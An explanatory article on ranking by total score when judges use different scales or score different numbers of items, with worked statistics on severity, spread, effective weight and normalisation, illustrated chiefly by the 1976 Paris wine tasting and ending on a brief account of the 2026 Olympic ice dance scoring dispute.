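# Ranking by total score when judges use different scales and items have different numbers of judges

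## Adding up judges' scores: the terms and the arithmetic

Ranking by total score means adding up the numbers that several judges give each item and ordering the items from the largest sum to the smallest. Wine tastings, skating competitions, grant panels, film websites and a few voting systems use this method or something close to it. A *judge* is anyone or anything that gives a numerical score, such as a reviewer, a voter, a critic or a piece of software. An *item* is whatever the judges score.

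A 7 from one judge may not mean the same thing as a 7 from another, and some items get more scores than others. Adding up the scores corrects for neither problem. Eight worked cases follow the arithmetic, each about one such problem.

### The score table

The scores form a table with one row per judge and one column per item. The grades below come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, where five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4.

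| Judge | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Rank sum | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The *total score* is the sum of a column, and the *mean score* is that total divided by the number of judges who scored the item. The *median* is the middle score once the column is sorted. The *trimmed mean* is the mean of the scores left after dropping the highest and the lowest. The *rank sum* is the sum of a column after each judge's row of scores has been converted to places (1st, 2nd, 3rd), so the lowest sum wins. The Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century, also adds up places but gives 0 points for last place, 1 for second to last and so on, so the highest sum wins.

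A reasonable person could argue for any of the three items. A has the highest total, mean and trimmed mean. B comes last on all three measures but has the highest median, because three of the five judges gave it a 3, and the median would be the same if its two zeros were 1s. A and C tie on rank sums. C also has a claim because three of the five judges put it above both A and B.

Every judge here scored every item, which makes this a *complete panel*. If any score is missing, the panel is *incomplete*. On a complete panel, the total and the mean always rank items in the same order, because every total is divided by the same number. On an incomplete panel, the two rankings can differ. An item with three scores of 7 has a total of 21 and a mean of 7. An item with two scores of 9 has a total of 18 and a mean of 9, so it ranks lower by total but higher by mean.

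The missing third score in effect counted as zero in the total. *Why don't you display the total of judging scores on an entry?*, a help page from the awards software maker Award Force, lists ordinary reasons for a missing score: a judge abstains over a conflict of interest, runs out of time, or overlooks a score. Because scores can be missing, the company's leaderboard shows averages.

On an incomplete panel, the ranking by total also depends on where the scale's zero lies. If 6 is subtracted from every score, a scale from 1 to 10 becomes one from −5 to 4. The three 7s become 1s and add up to 3, the two 9s become 3s and add up to 6, and the order flips, though no judge has changed an opinion. The means keep their order. A similar problem arises when philosophers compare populations of different sizes by total welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism, one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia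 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, and the resulting ranking can change with the amount.

### Severity and spread

*Severity* is how low or high a judge's scores are on average. *Spread* is how far apart those scores are, measured by their standard deviation or their range (the highest score minus the lowest). A judge who gives 2, 3 and 4 is more severe than one who gives 7, 8 and 9, but their spreads are equal. A judge who gives 1, 5 and 9 has a much wider spread.

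Differences in severity are easy to find. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared the average scores that experts gave business ideas and found large gaps between experts on many criteria. The gaps were widest on whether the need was real and how big the market was, the criteria that require a rater to assume the most about who the customers are.

None of this changes a ranking by totals on a complete panel. If one judge adds 2 to every score, every item's total goes up by 2 and the gaps between totals stay the same. The gaps also stay the same if each judge adds a different constant. The general result, from welfare economics, is that ranking by a sum requires the individual scales to share a unit but not a zero. Rank sums don't change either, because each judge still puts the items in the same order.

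A ranking by medians can change when one judge becomes more lenient. If judge 5 in the table adds 2 to each grade, giving 3, 2 and 4, the totals become 15, 11 and 14 and keep their order, but the medians go from 2, 3 and 2 to a three-way tie at 3. A ranking by trimmed means can also change, because a shift in one judge's severity can alter whose score is the highest or lowest in a column. So the usual advice that severity cancels out when every judge scores every item applies to sums and means, but not always to medians or trimmed means.

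On an incomplete panel, judges' severity affects sums and means as well. HeroX, a platform for prize competitions, explains on its help page that one judge may consider 75 out of 100 a great score while another gives 75 to the weakest submission. This difference biases the averages if each submission goes to only three of five judges, but not if every judge scores every submission. 100&Change, a MacArthur Foundation grant competition, warns applicants about the same problem, using a hypothetical generous judge and a hypothetical strict one, and corrects for it. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) examines a 2007 student paper competition in which 63 judges scored 58 papers and each judge read only three to five of them. The organisers had told the judges what each score meant, but the judges still appeared to read the scale differently.

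Spread is harder to dismiss than severity because it can change the ranking even when every judge scores every item. Suppose two judges each give A a 6 and B a 5, and a third gives A a 2 and B a 9. B wins by 19 to 14. If the third judge still prefers B but more mildly, giving A a 5 and B a 6, A wins by 17 to 16. The third judge's average is 5.5 both times, so the winner changed because that judge used a narrower range of scores, not because of severity.

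Whether B should have won the first time depends on the reason for the third judge's seven-point gap. If the third judge saw a big difference that the other two missed, the gap should count in the total. If the third judge simply uses the whole scale for everything, B won because of that habit. We can't tell which is true from the three rows of numbers, and most disputes about rescaling scores come down to this question.

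In some scoring systems, a judge's spread increases with severity. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) deals with raters who mark errors in a text, where a harsh rater's scores have a greater magnitude than a lenient rater's. If a rater marks twice as many errors in every text, the gaps between that rater's scores for good and bad texts double too. Harsh raters can then dominate a ranking of mean scores. One remedy in the paper is to multiply each rater's scores by a factor that gives all raters the same mean. This makes sense when a score of zero means no errors, but much less sense on a scale from 1 to 10, which has no true zero.

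### Effective weight

If the third judge could swing the contest by stretching a scale, it would help to have a number for that judge's influence. The usual measure is the *effective weight*:

effective weight of a judge = Cov(the judge's scores, the totals) ÷ Var(the totals)

The variance, Var, of a set of numbers is the average squared difference between each number and the set's mean. The covariance, Cov, of two paired sets is the average product of each pair's differences from their sets' means, so it is large and positive when the judge gives high scores to the items with high totals.

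The judges' weights add up to 1. Each weight is the covariance of a judge's scores with the totals, divided by the variance of the totals. Covariances add, so the judges' covariances sum to the covariance of the totals with themselves, which is that same variance.

With only two items, a judge's weight is the gap between that judge's two scores divided by the gap between the totals. In the contest that B won by five points, the third judge's gap was seven points, which gives a weight of 140%. The other two judges each favored A by one point, so each had a weight of −20%. A negative weight means that the judge ranked the two items in the opposite order to the totals. After the third judge narrowed their gap, the first two judges each had a weight of 100% and the third had −100%.

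A judge's influence on the totals comes from using a wide scale and from agreeing with the other judges, so judges with equal spread can have different weights. In the five-judge table, judges 1 and 3 have exactly the same standard deviation, about 1.25, but judge 1's effective weight is about 4% and judge 3's is about 62%. The weights differ because a judge's covariance with the totals is the judge's own variance plus the covariance with each of the other judges. Judge 1 put B two points above C, while the totals put C three points above B, so the other judges' scores cancelled much of what judge 1 contributed.

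The same arithmetic applies to any composite score, including school ratings, where indicators take the place of judges. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) examines Colorado's formula for rating high schools, which gives 40% to the growth of students' scores, 30% to their achievement and 30% to readiness for college and work. Across 420 schools, the achievement figures had nearly three times the variance of the growth figures. The effective weights were 28.7% for growth, 38.8% for achievement and 32.5% for readiness, so growth counted least although officials had meant it to count most. When Shear and Nath rescaled all three indicators to the same standard deviation before combining them, the weights became 40.7%, 30.3% and 29.0%, close to the intended ones.

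Effective weight is a good convention, but Shear and Nath point out that there are other ways to define influence. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, showed that the unique contribution of one component to the variance of a total has an unambiguous definition only if the components are uncorrelated, and judges' scores for the same items usually are correlated. A component's share also depends on which variance is being divided. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, worked through an invented exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four longer answers. The longer answers supplied about 42% of the variance in true scores, which reflects real differences between candidates, but about 68% of the error variance that affects the candidates' order.

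### Normalising before adding

*Normalisation* means rescaling each judge's scores before adding them. Three forms are common.

| Form | New score | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard score | (score − judge's mean) ÷ judge's standard deviation | the judge's severity and standard deviation |
| Range normalisation | (score − judge's lowest) ÷ (judge's highest − judge's lowest) | the judge's lowest score and range |
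| Conversion to ranks | the item's place in the judge's own order, 1 for the best | the size of every gap |

Standard scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every judge. Range normalisation gives each judge's lowest-scored item a 0 and highest-scored item a 1. Both formulas divide by zero if a judge gives every item the same score, so that case needs a separate rule.

A wins the contest with B under all three methods. With two items, a standard score can only be +1 or −1, a range-normalised score only 1 or 0, and a rank only 1 or 2. So the third judge's seven-point gap counts as much as a one-point gap, and the result is a majority vote. With more items, the methods keep more of the detail in the judges' scores and can disagree. In the five-judge table, A stays narrowly ahead of C on standard scores and range-normalised scores, and ties with C on ranks.

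In *Add or multiply?*, Tofallis (2014) describes the drawbacks of normalising scores. Standard scores and range-normalised scores do not preserve ratios, so they will not show that one raw score is double another. Range normalisation can also exaggerate a trivial difference. If class sizes in a set of schools run only from 28 to 33, the smallest and the largest end up at opposite ends of the scale. Standard scores are sensitive to one or two extreme values, which shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation. The choice of method can also change the ranking. With six candidates, five criteria (among them grades and an interview) and fixed weights, one candidate placed anywhere from second to sixth across four ways of normalising the same data.

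Normalisation can also cause *rank reversal*, where adding or removing one item changes the order of two others. Unlike a raw total, an item's normalised total depends on the other items' scores, because these help to set each judge's mean, range or order. In one of Tofallis's examples, which divides each score by the highest on that criterion, five candidates finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. Removing D and E and recomputing the totals puts C first and A last.

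When each judge scores only some of the items, a judge's low average may come from strictness or from a weak batch, and a standard score subtracts both. With three to five papers per judge, as in the student competition, batches can differ a lot in quality by chance.

Tofallis prefers to multiply the scores instead. If one judge doubles every score, every item's product doubles and the ranking stays the same, so differences in unit stop mattering. But adding a constant to one judge's scores can now change the winner, and a zero from one judge makes an item's product zero, whatever scores the other judges give it. Multiplying is better only if the judges' scales have a meaningful zero, and subjective rating scales mostly do not.

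### Why more judges help

A strong argument for adding up several judges' scores is that their errors partly cancel. Suppose each score is the item's true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent with variance σ². The sum of n judges' errors then has variance nσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by n and its variance by n², leaving σ²/n. With four judges, the mean has a quarter of one judge's error variance and half the typical error.

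The result holds only if the errors are uncorrelated. If every pair of judges has errors correlated at ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] (Arbuzov, 2026, *Decision System Engineering*). Adding judges cannot reduce this variance below ρσ².

It also requires the judges to be about equally reliable. If one judge's error variance is 1 and another's is 9, their mean has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is higher than the first judge's alone.

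The errors must also average out to zero, or the mean will settle on the wrong value. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) criticizes popular explanations of crowd accuracy for assuming this. The assumption can be weaker for a ranking when every judge scores every item, because a bias that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the order, while a bias towards particular items can. Averaging is still a reasonable choice when judges are biased. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that combining judgments almost always beats trying to pick the single best judge, unless one can identify that judge with certainty.

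Finally, all the judges have to be trying to measure the same true quality, in the same unit. This is plausible for a diver's entry into the water but may not be for a film, in which case σ² includes differences of taste as well as mistakes.

Adding a second judge reduces error more than having the same judge score twice. *Validity evidence and reliability of a simulated patient feedback instrument* separated the sources of variance in scores that raters gave to recorded medical role-plays. Real differences between the videos accounted for 79.4 units, raters' general severity for 8.7, raters' leanings towards particular videos for 18.2, and leftover error for 18.4. When every rater scores every video, general severity doesn't affect the ranking, so the error variance for one rater scoring once is 36.6. If the same rater scores everything twice, it falls only to 27.4, because the rater's leanings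 stay the same. With two raters scoring once each, it falls to 18.3.

The formula also applies to the item with three 7s and the item with two 9s. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 2, the 2-point gap between the two means has a standard error of √(4/3 + 4/2), or about 1.8. The item with two 9s has the higher mean, but a gap of that size could easily be luck.

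## The 1976 Paris wine tasting: the same judges, different spreads

On 24 May 1976 Steven Spurrier, an English wine merchant in Paris, and his American colleague Patricia Gallagher served ten red wines, four from Bordeaux and six from California, to nine French experts. The judges tasted blind and marked each wine out of 20. Spurrier just added up the marks, according to *Judgment of Paris*, a later book by George Taber of *Time* magazine, the only reporter present. A Californian wine, the 1973 Cabernet Sauvignon from Stag's Leap Wine Cellars, came first. A Californian Chardonnay won among the white wines. Taber's article about the tasting made the result famous.

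Every judge scored every red wine, so no judge's severity could affect the order of the totals. The order could still depend on the judges' spreads, which differed by a factor of three.

The scores below come from Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2020), in *Wine Ratings*. The columns are ordered by the nine official judges' total, from highest to lowest. Gallagher and Spurrier also scored the wines, but their scores did not count.

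| Judge | Stag's Leap | Mouton | Haut-Brion | Montrose | Ridge | Léoville | Mayacamas | Clos du Val | Heitz | Freemark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brejoux | 14 | 16 | 17 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| de Villaine | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Dovaz | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Dubois-Millot | 16 | 16 | 13.5 | 17 | 7 | 11 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
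| Kahn | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Oliver | 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Tari | 13 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Vannequé | 16.5 | 16 | 17 | 11 | 15.5 | 8 | 3 | 16.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Vrinat | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| **Total of nine** | 127.5 | 126 | 125.5 | 122 | 103.5 | 97 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 84 | 77 |
| Gallagher | 14 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
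| Spurrier | 14 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| **Total of eleven** | 155.5 | 155 | 145.5 | 150 | 133.5 | 123 | 107.5 | 111.5 | 114 | 104 |

Mouton, Haut-Brion, Montrose and Léoville Las Cases are the French wines. Stag's Leap beat Mouton by 1.5 points out of a possible 180. Only 5.5 points separate the top four, and the Ridge is 18.5 points behind fourth place.

### Spread and influence in Paris

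The next table lists the official judges from widest to narrowest spread, with each judge's mean, standard deviation and effective weight. The last column gives the effective weight after replacing each judge's marks with ranks from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective weight in the totals | Effective weight in the rank sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vannequé | 11.95 | 4.81 | 16.3% | 12.7% |
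| Kahn | 9.20 | 4.53 | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| de Villaine | 11.00 | 3.74 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Brejoux | 12.00 | 3.58 | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Dubois-Millot | 11.60 | 3.52 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Vrinat | 11.70 | 2.93 | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Oliver | 11.60 | 1.96 | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Dovaz | 11.40 | 1.91 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Tari | 13.50 | 1.63 | −1.5% | −1.7% |

Odette Kahn, the editor of a French wine magazine, gave the lowest marks on average, and Pierre Tari, of Château Giscours in Bordeaux, gave the highest, more than four points above hers. Christian Vannequé, a sommelier, gave marks from 3 to 17, while Tari never went below 11. Oliver, Dovaz and Tari made up a third of the jury but together had less than 6% of the weight.

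Some of a judge's spread comes from how they learned to use the scale. A wine blog, Wine Gourd (2017), compares the Paris marks with those from a partial re-run later in 1976, where American tasters scored considerably higher. The Americans were probably using a 20-point system from the University of California at Davis that keeps much of the bottom of the scale for faulty wines. French tasters still often use far more of the 20 points. But all nine official judges in Paris were French, so nationality can't explain why Vannequé's marks varied three times as much as Tari's.

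Aubert de Villaine, of the Burgundy estate Domaine de la Romanée-Conti, had only the third-widest spread but the largest effective weight, because his marks rose and fell with the other judges'. Tari's weight was slightly negative, mostly because he liked the Ridge and the Heitz best and put Mouton last.

Effective weight measures a judge's influence on the whole order of ten wines, so a judge with almost none can still strongly affect which wine wins. Michel Dovaz, the clearest example, had a weight of 1.6% but scored Mouton five points above Stag's Leap, the largest gap any official judge gave those two wines. If he had spread his marks 30% more widely around their average, the two wines would have tied, and with any wider spread Mouton would have won.

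Kahn's scores had the opposite effect. She gave Stag's Leap 15 and each of the next three wines 12. If she had kept the same order and average but halved her spread, Stag's Leap and Mouton would have tied at 124.6. Even then, her spread would have been wider than Tari's, Dovaz's or Oliver's.

Without Kahn's marks, Mouton wins with 114, ahead of Haut-Brion with 113.5 and Stag's Leap with 112.5. Frank (2026) reports in *The Judgment at 50*, a *Wine Spectator* anniversary article, that Kahn was dismayed by the actual result and asked unsuccessfully for her scorecard back.

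She wasn't the only judge whose absence would have changed the result:

| Judge left out | Winner by total |
| --- | --- |
| Brejoux, de Villaine, Dovaz or Vrinat | Stag's Leap |
| Kahn or Tari | Mouton |
| Dubois-Millot or Oliver | Haut-Brion |
| Vannequé | Stag's Leap and Montrose tie |

Stag's Leap loses its outright win in five of the nine removals, including the removal of Tari, whose effective weight was about zero. So differing spreads do affect who wins, but a lead this small would be fragile even if all the judges had used the scale in the same way. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2022), in *Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time*, point out that Stag's Leap would have tied with Mouton if Vannequé had given it 15 instead of 16.5.

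One can also treat the nine judges as a sample of possible judges. Their preferences between the top two wines varied enough that the 1.5-point margin has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Ranking the same marks six ways

The order of the top four wines depends on the method. The standard scores and range-normalised scores in this table are sums over the nine judges. For the rank sums, wines tied on a judge's card each get the average of the places they occupy, and the lowest sum wins.

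| Method | Stag's Leap | Mouton | Haut-Brion | Montrose | First with nine judges | First with eleven judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 127.5 | 126 | 125.5 | 122 | Stag's Leap | Stag's Leap |
| Trimmed mean | 14.43 | 14.14 | 14.07 | 13.43 | Stag's Leap | Stag's Leap |
| Standard scores | 6.07 | 5.97 | 5.60 | 5.74 | Stag's Leap | Mouton |
| Range normalisation | 7.02 | 6.87 | 6.73 | 6.85 | Stag's Leap | Stag's Leap |
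| Rank sum | 32.5 | 36.5 | 30 | 32.5 | Haut-Brion | Stag's Leap and Montrose tie |
| Median | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | four-way tie | Stag's Leap, Mouton and Montrose tie |

With the official jury, Stag's Leap stays first under both kinds of rescaling, though only narrowly with standard scores. The usual complaint about the tasting is that judges with a wide spread of scores had too much influence. Giving every judge the same standard deviation doesn't change the winner, but it moves Montrose above Haut-Brion into third place.

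The top four wines all have the same median score. Ties like this are common when a few judges use a coarse scale, and they are why majority judgment, a voting system that compares medians, needs elaborate tie-breaking rules.

Of the six methods, only rank sums put Haut-Brion first, because five judges scored it above Stag's Leap and three scored it below. De Villaine gave both a 15. Montrose also beats Stag's Leap, five judges to three. Stag's Leap has a higher total than Haut-Brion because the judges who preferred it did so by larger margins. Together, Kahn, Dubois-Millot and Oliver gave it 9.5 points more than Haut-Brion, while the five judges who preferred Haut-Brion gave that wine only 7.5 points more.

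Whether that should count as a win for Stag's Leap depends on whether Oliver's four points meant more than, say, the single point by which Tari and Vrinat each preferred Haut-Brion. Oliver's marks had a narrow spread, so four points was a large gap for him. In standard scores, it is larger than the three-point gaps of Kahn and Brejoux.

### Nine judges or eleven

Spurrier gave Haut-Brion 8, his lowest mark of the day, and Gallagher placed it second to last. With their marks included, Haut-Brion drops from first to fourth on rank sums and from third to fourth on totals. Stag's Leap still wins on totals, but only by half a point. On standard scores Mouton wins by 7.40 to 7.03, because Gallagher preferred it by one point and her marks had a narrow spread.

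Sources disagree about which judges' scores counted. Taber says that Spurrier announced only the official jury's results, and that the winning wineries received these separately from the results that included Spurrier's and Gallagher's scores. But Spurrier wrote in 1996 that he had added the judges' marks and divided by eleven. Hulkower (2021), in *Contre-degustation Olympiades du Vin According to Borda*, repeats Spurrier's recollection, taking it from the best-known statistical study of the tasting, by the Princeton economists Orley Ashenfelter and Richard Quandt.

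Ashenfelter and Quandt's *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically* used all eleven judges. It proposed adding up ranks instead of scores, and concluded that Spurrier had made no mistake in declaring the Californian wine the winner. Across the eleven judges, Stag's Leap and Montrose tie with a rank total of 40.5, followed by Mouton at 42 and Haut-Brion at 49. Taber considers the use of eleven judges a flaw and traces it to a July 1976 wine newsletter that printed the combined scores.

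In 2009 Neal Hulkower applied the Borda count to the scores of the nine official judges and got a different winner, Haut-Brion, with 60 points against 57.5 for both Stag's Leap and Montrose. The Borda count gives the same order as the rank sum, so he and the Princeton economists were in effect using the same method. Their winners differed because he counted nine judges and they counted eleven. With eleven judges, the Borda count puts Stag's Leap and Montrose in a tie for first.

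### Removing wines that couldn't win

Suppose Spurrier had left out the Clos du Val, the Heitz and the Freemark Abbey, the Californian wines that finished eighth, ninth and tenth on totals. If each judge gave the remaining seven wines the same marks as before, their totals would stay the same, and so would their order.

The rank sums do change. Haut-Brion won with 30 against 32.5 when there were ten wines. With seven, Stag's Leap has 26, and Haut-Brion and Montrose have 26.5 each. Stag's Leap now beats Haut-Brion though no judge has changed a mark on either wine, which is called a rank reversal.

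The reversal comes mainly from two scorecards. Dovaz had put all three missing wines above Stag's Leap, so removing them moves it up three places on his card, from a tie for eighth to a tie for fifth. Tari had put two of them above Stag's Leap and tied it with the third, so it gains another 2.5 places there. Haut-Brion had fewer of the three wines above it on any card, and it gains 3.5 places in all, compared with 6.5 for Stag's Leap.

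Taking out more wines can flip the order back. With only the top four wines, Haut-Brion and Montrose would tie at 20.5 and Stag's Leap would have 23. So the Borda winner of the Paris tasting depends on how many mediocre Californian wines Spurrier included. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, implies that any reasonable way of combining rankings can have some problem of this kind.

Standard scores have the same weakness. If the Mayacamas, which came seventh in Paris, is left out, Mouton beats Stag's Leap. Dovaz had given the Mayacamas an 8, his lowest mark. Without it, the standard deviation of his marks falls from 1.91 to 1.62, so his five-point preference for Mouton over Stag's Leap grows from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.1. This increase is far larger than the lead Stag's Leap had. Range normalisation also puts Mouton first without the Mayacamas, because Dovaz's range shrinks from seven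 points to five.

Raw totals avoid this only in the arithmetic, because a judge's mark for one wine may still depend on the other wines in the tasting. Kahn complained in print that each Californian wine with high marks had followed a Californian wine with poor marks, which flattered it. Taber answers that Spurrier's team had served the wines in random order. A random order prevents anyone from arranging such a sequence, but a good wine can still benefit if a bad one happens to come before it.

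### Scores or ranks

Ashenfelter and Quandt objected that adding up marks may give more weight to judges who spread their marks widely. Converting the marks to ranks, they wrote, "guarantees that each judge has the same influence on the outcome". Hulkower made the same objection more strongly, calling the addition of marks a violation of "one man, one vote".

Ranks give the judges nearly the same spread (ties make a small difference), and in Paris they reduce the weights of Vannequé and Kahn and raise Oliver's. But Tari's effective weight on rank sums is still about −2% and Vrinat's is 18%, because a judge's weight also depends on agreement with the other judges. The Princeton economists can fairly claim only that ranks stop judges from gaining influence by using more of the scale.

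Hulkower tries to measure the distortion in a similar tasting, held in Beaune in 1980, by dividing each judge's total points by the total of the judge who gave the fewest. This ratio seems to miss the problem, because it measures severity, which does not affect the ranking when every judge scores every wine. By this ratio, Tari, who gave 135 points in Paris, had almost one and a half times the influence of Kahn, who gave 92. But Tari's effective weight was −1.5% and Kahn's was 17.5%. Hulkower's comparison of the two methods is more useful. In Beaune, the Borda count swapped a few neighbouring wines but did not change the winner of either flight.

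The main objection to ranks is that they discard strength of opinion. Bodington (2025), in *Wine stars and bars*, lists this among the difficulties with wine scores, alongside the problem of judges who use a wide range. Kahn gave the Heitz and the Clos du Val 2 each, the Freemark Abbey 5 and the Ridge 7. Ranks record only that these were her bottom four wines.

Hulkower, following the mathematician Donald Saari, defends the Borda count by arguing that the number of wines a judge places between two others measures how strongly the judge prefers one to the other. This works well when the wines are evenly spaced in quality and badly when they are bunched together. Dovaz gave Haut-Brion 12 and Stag's Leap 10, and because he had given so many wines 10, 11 or 12, that two-point gap became five places. Kahn scored Stag's Leap three points above Haut-Brion, but that gap became only three and a half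 places. Counting the wines in between also lets the Heitz's placement determine which of two other wines ranks higher.

Spurrier asked the judges for marks, and Hulkower concedes that they might have ordered the wines differently if they had been asked to rank them. Many of the ties would probably have disappeared. Oliver gave three wines 14, three 12 and three 10, so he may have been sorting the wines into groups rather than ranking them.

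Computer simulations of wine tastings give some support to using scores, because averaging the marks generally recovers the correct order more accurately than averaging the ranks. But the programmer chooses the simulated judges' spreads, so the advantage could disappear on a jury where one judge's habits are extreme. The Paris marks don't clearly favor either method. The judges with the widest spreads, Vannequé and Kahn, used most of their extra range on wines they disliked. Those low marks did little to separate Stag's Leap from Mouton, whereas Kahn's top mark of 15 did affect the gap.

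*Shapley Ranking of Wines* (Ginsburgh and Zang, 2013) proposes another method, in which judges give neither scores nor ranks. Each judge names a group of wines worth approving and has one vote, which those wines share equally. The method uses a formula from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint venture.

Gergaud and colleagues build on this idea by discarding every mark below a threshold and dividing each judge's single vote among the remaining wines in proportion to their marks. Judges can't gain influence by using a wide scale, since each has only one vote. With all eleven judges, Stag's Leap comes first at a threshold of 10, which they admit is arbitrary, but Mouton comes first at a threshold of 15.

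Raising the threshold to 15 again makes the result depend on how each judge uses the scale. Oliver and Spurrier gave no wine more than 14, so their votes no longer count. Dovaz gave only one wine, Mouton, a 15, so it gets his whole vote, and Stag's Leap gets Kahn's for the same reason. Gergaud and colleagues would normally equalise the judges' scales before applying a threshold, but they considered ten wines too few for that. They conclude that different plausible ways of building a consensus produce different rankings.

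Bodington's own remedy is the Plackett–Luce model, which he tried on the white wines from the same day. The model assigns each wine a probability of being a judge's first choice, then assumes that the judge picks second place in the same way from the remaining wines, and so on. The best estimates are the probabilities that make the judges' actual orders most likely. Chateau Montelena, the Californian Chardonnay that had won on totals, fell to second behind a French wine, the Meursault Charmes. The judges had disagreed much more about the Montelena than about the Meursault. The model takes disagreement into account in a reasonable way, but it uses only each judge's order, so it discards the same information as a rank sum. It also doesn't show whether the disagreement over the Montelena came from bad tasting or from a difference in taste.

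### How far to trust the tasters

Splitting the variance of the marks, as for the raters of medical role-plays, gives some evidence of how reliable the nine judges were. After each judge's severity is removed, differences between the wines account for about 3.8 units of variance and everything else for about 8.7. The signal, meaning the share of variance that comes from differences between the wines, is therefore about 30% for a single judge, against 68% for a single rater of the role-plays. Averaging nine judges cuts the 8.7 to just under 1 and raises the signal to about 80%.

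That seems good enough to trust the broad order. But most of the signal is in the gap between the top four wines and the other six, so the average can separate Haut-Brion from the Freemark Abbey and may still be useless for separating Haut-Brion from Mouton. The calculation also treats the judges as equally noisy, which they probably weren't.

The jury also agreed, on the whole, that the French wines were better. The nine judges gave them an average of 13.1 and the Californian wines 10.5. Taber summarises an analysis by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who found a gap of 2 points with all eleven judges and a tie for first place between Stag's Leap and Mouton. *Time* had reported that California defeated all Gaul, but only one Californian wine beat every French wine, by 1.5 points in total score, and California had six entries to France's four.

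Domenic Cicchetti, a statistician who analyzed these data several times, had rejected an earlier finding that the Americans won, because it depended on converting marks to ranks. That objection doesn't apply to Spurrier's result, which came from the marks. *The Paris 1976 Wine Tastings Revisited Once More* (Cicchetti, 2006) divides the eleven tasters into five consistent and six inconsistent ones. The two groups produced quite different results, and he warned against relying on the full panel alone.

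This split calls for caution. Each judge tasted each wine only once, so we can't tell whether Tari would have given the Ridge a 17 again. The data can show only whether a judge agrees with the others, and keeping the judges who agree guarantees a panel that agrees more, whether or not they are right. Removing the outliers doesn't settle the contest either. Without Tari, Dovaz and Oliver, the three judges with the least effective weight, Stag's Leap still beats Haut-Brion on totals, 90.5 to 89.5, and Haut-Brion still wins on rank sums.

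Pouring the same wine twice in one session without telling the judges tests their consistency, but competitions rarely do it. Drawing on studies that have, Bodington reports that judges' marks agree on average, but that about 10% of judges give marks that look no different from random numbers. He thinks such judges should have no influence on the result. A plain sum counts their marks the same as anyone else's, and if they use a wide scale, they can move the totals more than a careful judge who uses a narrower one. Rescaling doesn't help, since it would raise the weight of a random judge with a narrow spread.

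Spurrier doubted the result's repeatability himself. Soon after the tasting he told an American newspaper that nobody should expect ten people drinking twenty wines to give the same answers twice. Re-tastings gave him some support, with different judges each time:

| Tasting of the reds | Winner | Stag's Leap | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, 1978, 99 tasters | Stag's Leap | 1st | Heitz, 9th in Paris, came 2nd |
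| *Wine Spectator*, 1986, six judges | Heitz | 4th | Haut-Brion came last of ten |
| New York, 1986, eight judges | Clos du Val, 8th in Paris | 6th | Haut-Brion came last of nine |

Taber finds the later results surprisingly similar to the original, and they are similar on whether California could compete with Bordeaux. But the order of the wines, which is what a total score produces, was not similar at all in 1986. Part of the difference must be due to age, since the wines had spent ten more years in the bottle, and the judges were American by then. A re-tasting can't separate the effects of age and different judges from inconsistent judging.

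Gergaud and colleagues compared critics' ratings of other vintages of the same ten wines, from 1968 to 2021. After they adjusted for how good each year was in each region, Haut-Brion came first and Stag's Leap eighth. Stag's Leap beat the average Californian rating in one of the 27 years with data. The researchers conclude that either the Paris judges overrated the 1973 Stag's Leap or 1973 was an unusually good vintage for that winery. The ratings don't show which, because they are for other vintages.

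## Olympic ice dance in 2026: one judge far from the panel

At the Winter Olympics in Milan in February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance by 1.43 points, with 225.82 to 224.39 for the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates (NBC Olympics). Ice dance has two parts, a rhythm dance and a free dance, and nine judges score each. In the free dance, the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, put the French couple 7.71 points ahead, at 137.45 to 129.74. She was the only judge who gave the Americans less than 130, according to The Express Tribune's *Winter Olympics judge faces rigging claims after ice dance gold score dispute* (2026). According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the Americans would have won gold without her scores.

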